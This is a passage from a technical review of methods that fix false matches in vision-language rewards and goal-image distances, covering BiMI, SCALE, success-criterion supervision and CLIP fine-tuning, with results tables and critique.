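Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) for agents that follow written walkthroughs. The earlier reward design let an agent collect similarity rewards step after step for behaviour that did not carry out the instruction. BiMI changes that design in three ways.

The agent earns a reward only if its similarity score reaches a threshold, q̂, which the designer sets using recordings known to match their instructions. To reward at least 90% of true matches, for example, the designer picks the score that 90% of those recordings reach. This limits how many true matches go unrewarded, but not how many false matches earn a reward.

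**A single payment.** The agent can collect the reward for each instruction only once.

**A frequency penalty.** The program calculates how often the agent's behaviour passed the threshold for each instruction in the previous round of training. If that share is p(l) for instruction l, the reward is

r = max( 1[score ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0 )

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An instruction that the agent seems to fulfil at 60% of steps pays 0.4, and one that it seems to fulfil at 2% of steps pays 0.98. The idea is that a match that occurs almost all the time is probably false.

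The table uses the same score as before. Pixl2R is the reward model that judges a single frame, and DEIR is the exploration reward.

| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R, threshold and single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, all of BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
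| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, BiMI raised the score from 12.4 to 37.5, and about three quarters of the gain came from the threshold and one-time reward. In Crafter, the score fell from 9.40 to 7.95. The threshold and one-time reward had helped slightly there, so the frequency penalty caused the drop. The same thing happened with ELLM-, the reward model that judges several frames. Huang and colleagues attribute the mixed results in Crafter to the nature of its tasks. One possible reason is that the penalty can't distinguish common errors from common successes, so it also reduces the reward for things an agent often does correctly.

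Comparing BiMI only with the reward it repairs makes it look more useful than it is. In Crafter, every agent with a walkthrough reward did worse than the agent with no added reward. In Minigrid, BiMI and exploration together scored barely higher than exploration alone. The repaired reward clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, where adding it to exploration raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267. Agents there also received far fewer rewards for falling off cliffs and grabbed the key in the first room more often.

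These results support the view that false rewards were holding the agents back, but less directly than the drawer experiment does, because BiMI changes how much reward an agent can collect and when, as well as how often the reward is false.

### Making distance follow the task state

Planners that minimize the distance to a goal image need a different repair, because an encoder can record an object's position while barely changing the distance when the object moves. SCALE (State-CAlibrated Latent Embeddings), by Hu and colleagues, addresses this while LeWorldModel is being trained. Each training step samples 4,096 pairs of images. For pair k, let xₖ be the squared distance between the embeddings and yₖ the squared distance between the simulator states. SCALE adds the loss

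L = 1 − correlation(x, y)

with a weight of 0.1. The encoder can lower this loss by placing images farther apart when their states are farther apart. The simulator's state is needed only for training, and the planner works exactly as before.

To test whether the distance itself mattered, Hu and colleagues also trained a control with the same state information. A small network, which they discarded after training, had to predict the state from the control's embedding. This makes the state easy to recover but does not require distances between embeddings to reflect it.

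The table shows the rank correlation between embedding distance and state distance, and the success rate with iCEM, a version of CEM designed to need fewer samples. The success rates are averages over five search budgets, from 30 to 9,000 predicted futures per plan.

| Task | Correlation: original | Control | SCALE | Success: original | Control | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
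| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

SCALE raised success on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. With ordinary CEM, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points. The control left the correlations almost unchanged and helped less consistently, and it lowered success on PointMaze.

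In Two-Room, the control gained less than a point and SCALE gained ten, which is good evidence that the embedding distance had been the problem. In Push-T, the control did slightly better than SCALE while barely changing the correlation, so the low correlation was not what held planning back there. This fits Bhosikar and colleagues' finding that the correlation mostly reflects distances between widely separated blocks.

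SCALE also changed the world model's predictions. In Two-Room, the model's rollout error relative to the spread of the embeddings was 21% lower, so better predictions may explain part of the gain. Cube is a cleaner comparison because SCALE lowered the rollout error there by only 0.7% and still raised success by 6.5 points. The control lowered the error by 25% and raised success by 4.1 points.

More weight on the loss doesn't always help. In PointMaze, average success was 80% without the loss, 92% with a weight of 0.03, 83% with the standard weight of 0.1 and 75% with a weight of 1. Hu and colleagues measured state distance there as the straight-line distance between two ball positions. This ignores the maze's walls, so forcing embeddings to match it too closely could mislead a planner. But the state distance in Two-Room also ignores a wall, and success there kept rising with the weight, to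 96%. These comparisons come from single training runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### Supervising what decides success

Hara and Suzuki used the task's definition of success to choose what to teach the world model. Success at stacking depends on where the cube and the hand end up, so they trained the model to make those two positions easy to recover. A linear readout predicted each position from the encoder's embedding and also from the world model's predicted embedding. They added the readout's error to the training loss and discarded the readout after training.

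Hara and Suzuki's method resembles Hu and colleagues' control, and the gains are similar. Supervising both hand and object raised success by 3.5 points on Push-T and 3.3 on Cube. Hu and colleagues' control gained 3.6 and 2.4 points with ordinary CEM.

The most informative results come from supervising only part of what success requires. The table shows the change in stacking success, in percentage points. In some trials the cube starts close enough to its goal that only the hand has to move, and in others the robot also has to move the cube.

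| World model | Supervised | All trials | Only the hand has to move | Cube has to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Hand | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| LeWorldModel | Both | +5.05 | +9.1 | +1.2 |
| Frozen DINOv2 (small) | Hand | +7.1 | +9.3 | +5.1 |
| Frozen DINOv2 (small) | Cube | −7.7 | −19.8 | +3.2 |
| Frozen DINOv2 (small) | Both | +4.2 | +2.7 | +5.5 |

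With LeWorldModel, supervising one position helped in the trials that depended on that position and hurt in the others. These effects nearly cancelled, so the overall success rate barely changed. Supervising both positions raised it by 5.05 points.

In the system with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, supervising the cube alone lowered the overall success rate by 7.7 points. The system had about 94 fewer successes in the 474 trials where only the hand had to move, and about 17 more in the other 526. Because the encoder was frozen, the extra loss term could change only the predictor trained on top of it, so this was not strictly a repair of the encoder.

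On stacking, the model supervised only on the cube gave a more accurate readout of the hand's position than the original model did, yet it succeeded less often when only the hand had to move. The lower success rate therefore can't be explained by the model losing track of the hand, and Hara and Suzuki do not know what caused it. They also found that a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder gave a better readout but a lower success rate.

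They recommend supervising everything in the success criterion, since this never significantly lowered success in their main experiments. But it is not always the best choice. In a task where the robot inserts a coffee pod, supervising the pod alone raised success by 3.9 points, while supervising the pod and hand together lowered it by 0.6 points. Each result also comes from one training run. Five stacking models supervised on both positions, with different weights and random seeds, gained from 1.35 to 11.35 points, so differences of a few points between rows of the table could be chance.

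### Fine-tuning CLIP on visual detail

Researchers have also tried to remove CLIP's blind spots without targeting a particular task. In un2CLIP, Li and colleagues start with a generator that redraws a picture from its CLIP embedding. They freeze the generator and fine-tune the encoder so that the redrawn picture comes closer to the original, which forces the embedding to hold more detail. Freezing the generator also helps keep the image embeddings close to those of matching sentences.

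On the test built from CLIP-blind pairs, the original CLIP's score rose from 26 of the 135 pairs (19.3%) to 44 (32.6%). But its score on the 15 orientation pairs fell from two to zero. That drop is small enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to expect better rewards for turning an object the right way round.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, adjusted CLIP's image encoder so that its similarity scores for pairs of pictures moved toward DINOv2's, with a penalty for straying from the original embeddings. This directly targets the mismatch that defines a blind pair. The gains were modest. In one version of CLIP, accuracy at counting objects in simple computer-generated scenes rose from 19.4% to 21.1%, and accuracy at judging their distance rose from 20.2% to 23.4%.

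Li and colleagues tested their encoder on blind pairs, on labelling regions of images, and inside a language model that answers questions about pictures. Gong and colleagues ran similar tests on theirs, along with image classification and retrieval. Nobody tested either encoder against an optimizer, such as an agent trained on its scores, so it remains unknown whether they produce fewer false matches. They could even do worse in some tasks, because an embedding that holds more detail may also respond more to details that don't matter, such as the pattern on a floor.

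A simple test would be to retrain the crossed-arms humanoid with one of these encoders. The optimizer has to run again on the repaired score because new false matches can replace the old ones. This happened when Freiberger and colleagues narrowed the gap between image and text embeddings.

A more targeted kind of fine-tuning has passed such a test. Jiang and colleagues trained their reward model to give distant targets lower scores, and agents then hunted better in Minecraft. But the researchers had to decide in advance that the original model failed to account for the target's size on the screen.

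### What someone still has to specify

Specifying a goal with a sentence or picture is attractive because nobody has to list which features of the scene matter. Most of the successful repairs require someone to supply part of that list. For the re-rendered reward, someone has to match the words of the instruction to objects in the simulator. Hara and Suzuki's method requires the success criterion and recorded positions for everything in that criterion. BiMI requires recordings already matched to instructions, which Huang and colleagues obtained from the games' internal data.

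This weakens the case for the re-rendered reward in particular. A simulator that can put the drawers back also records how far each one has opened, and training directly on that measurement worked just as well. The re-rendered reward saves the designer from writing a new formula for every task, which could help a lot with goals like folding a shirt, where positions alone don't define success. But it has been tested only on tasks where such a formula was easy to write.

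SCALE requires less judgement. Hu and colleagues chose the state variables by hand, but using everything the simulator recorded worked about as well. In seven of eight comparisons, average success differed by no more than 1.2 points, and in the eighth the full state did better by 2.6. The state information is needed only to train the world model. After that, a person can specify any number of goals with pictures alone.

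The simulator's designer still chooses which objects to track. SCALE also gives every recorded variable equal weight after rescaling, although a task may depend on only one of them. Outside a simulator, the position of a robot's hand can be calculated from the angles of its arm joints, but Hara and Suzuki note that locating objects would require motion capture or a separate estimator. An estimator that works from camera images could also miss some differences between states, and training would then copy those errors into the planner's distances.
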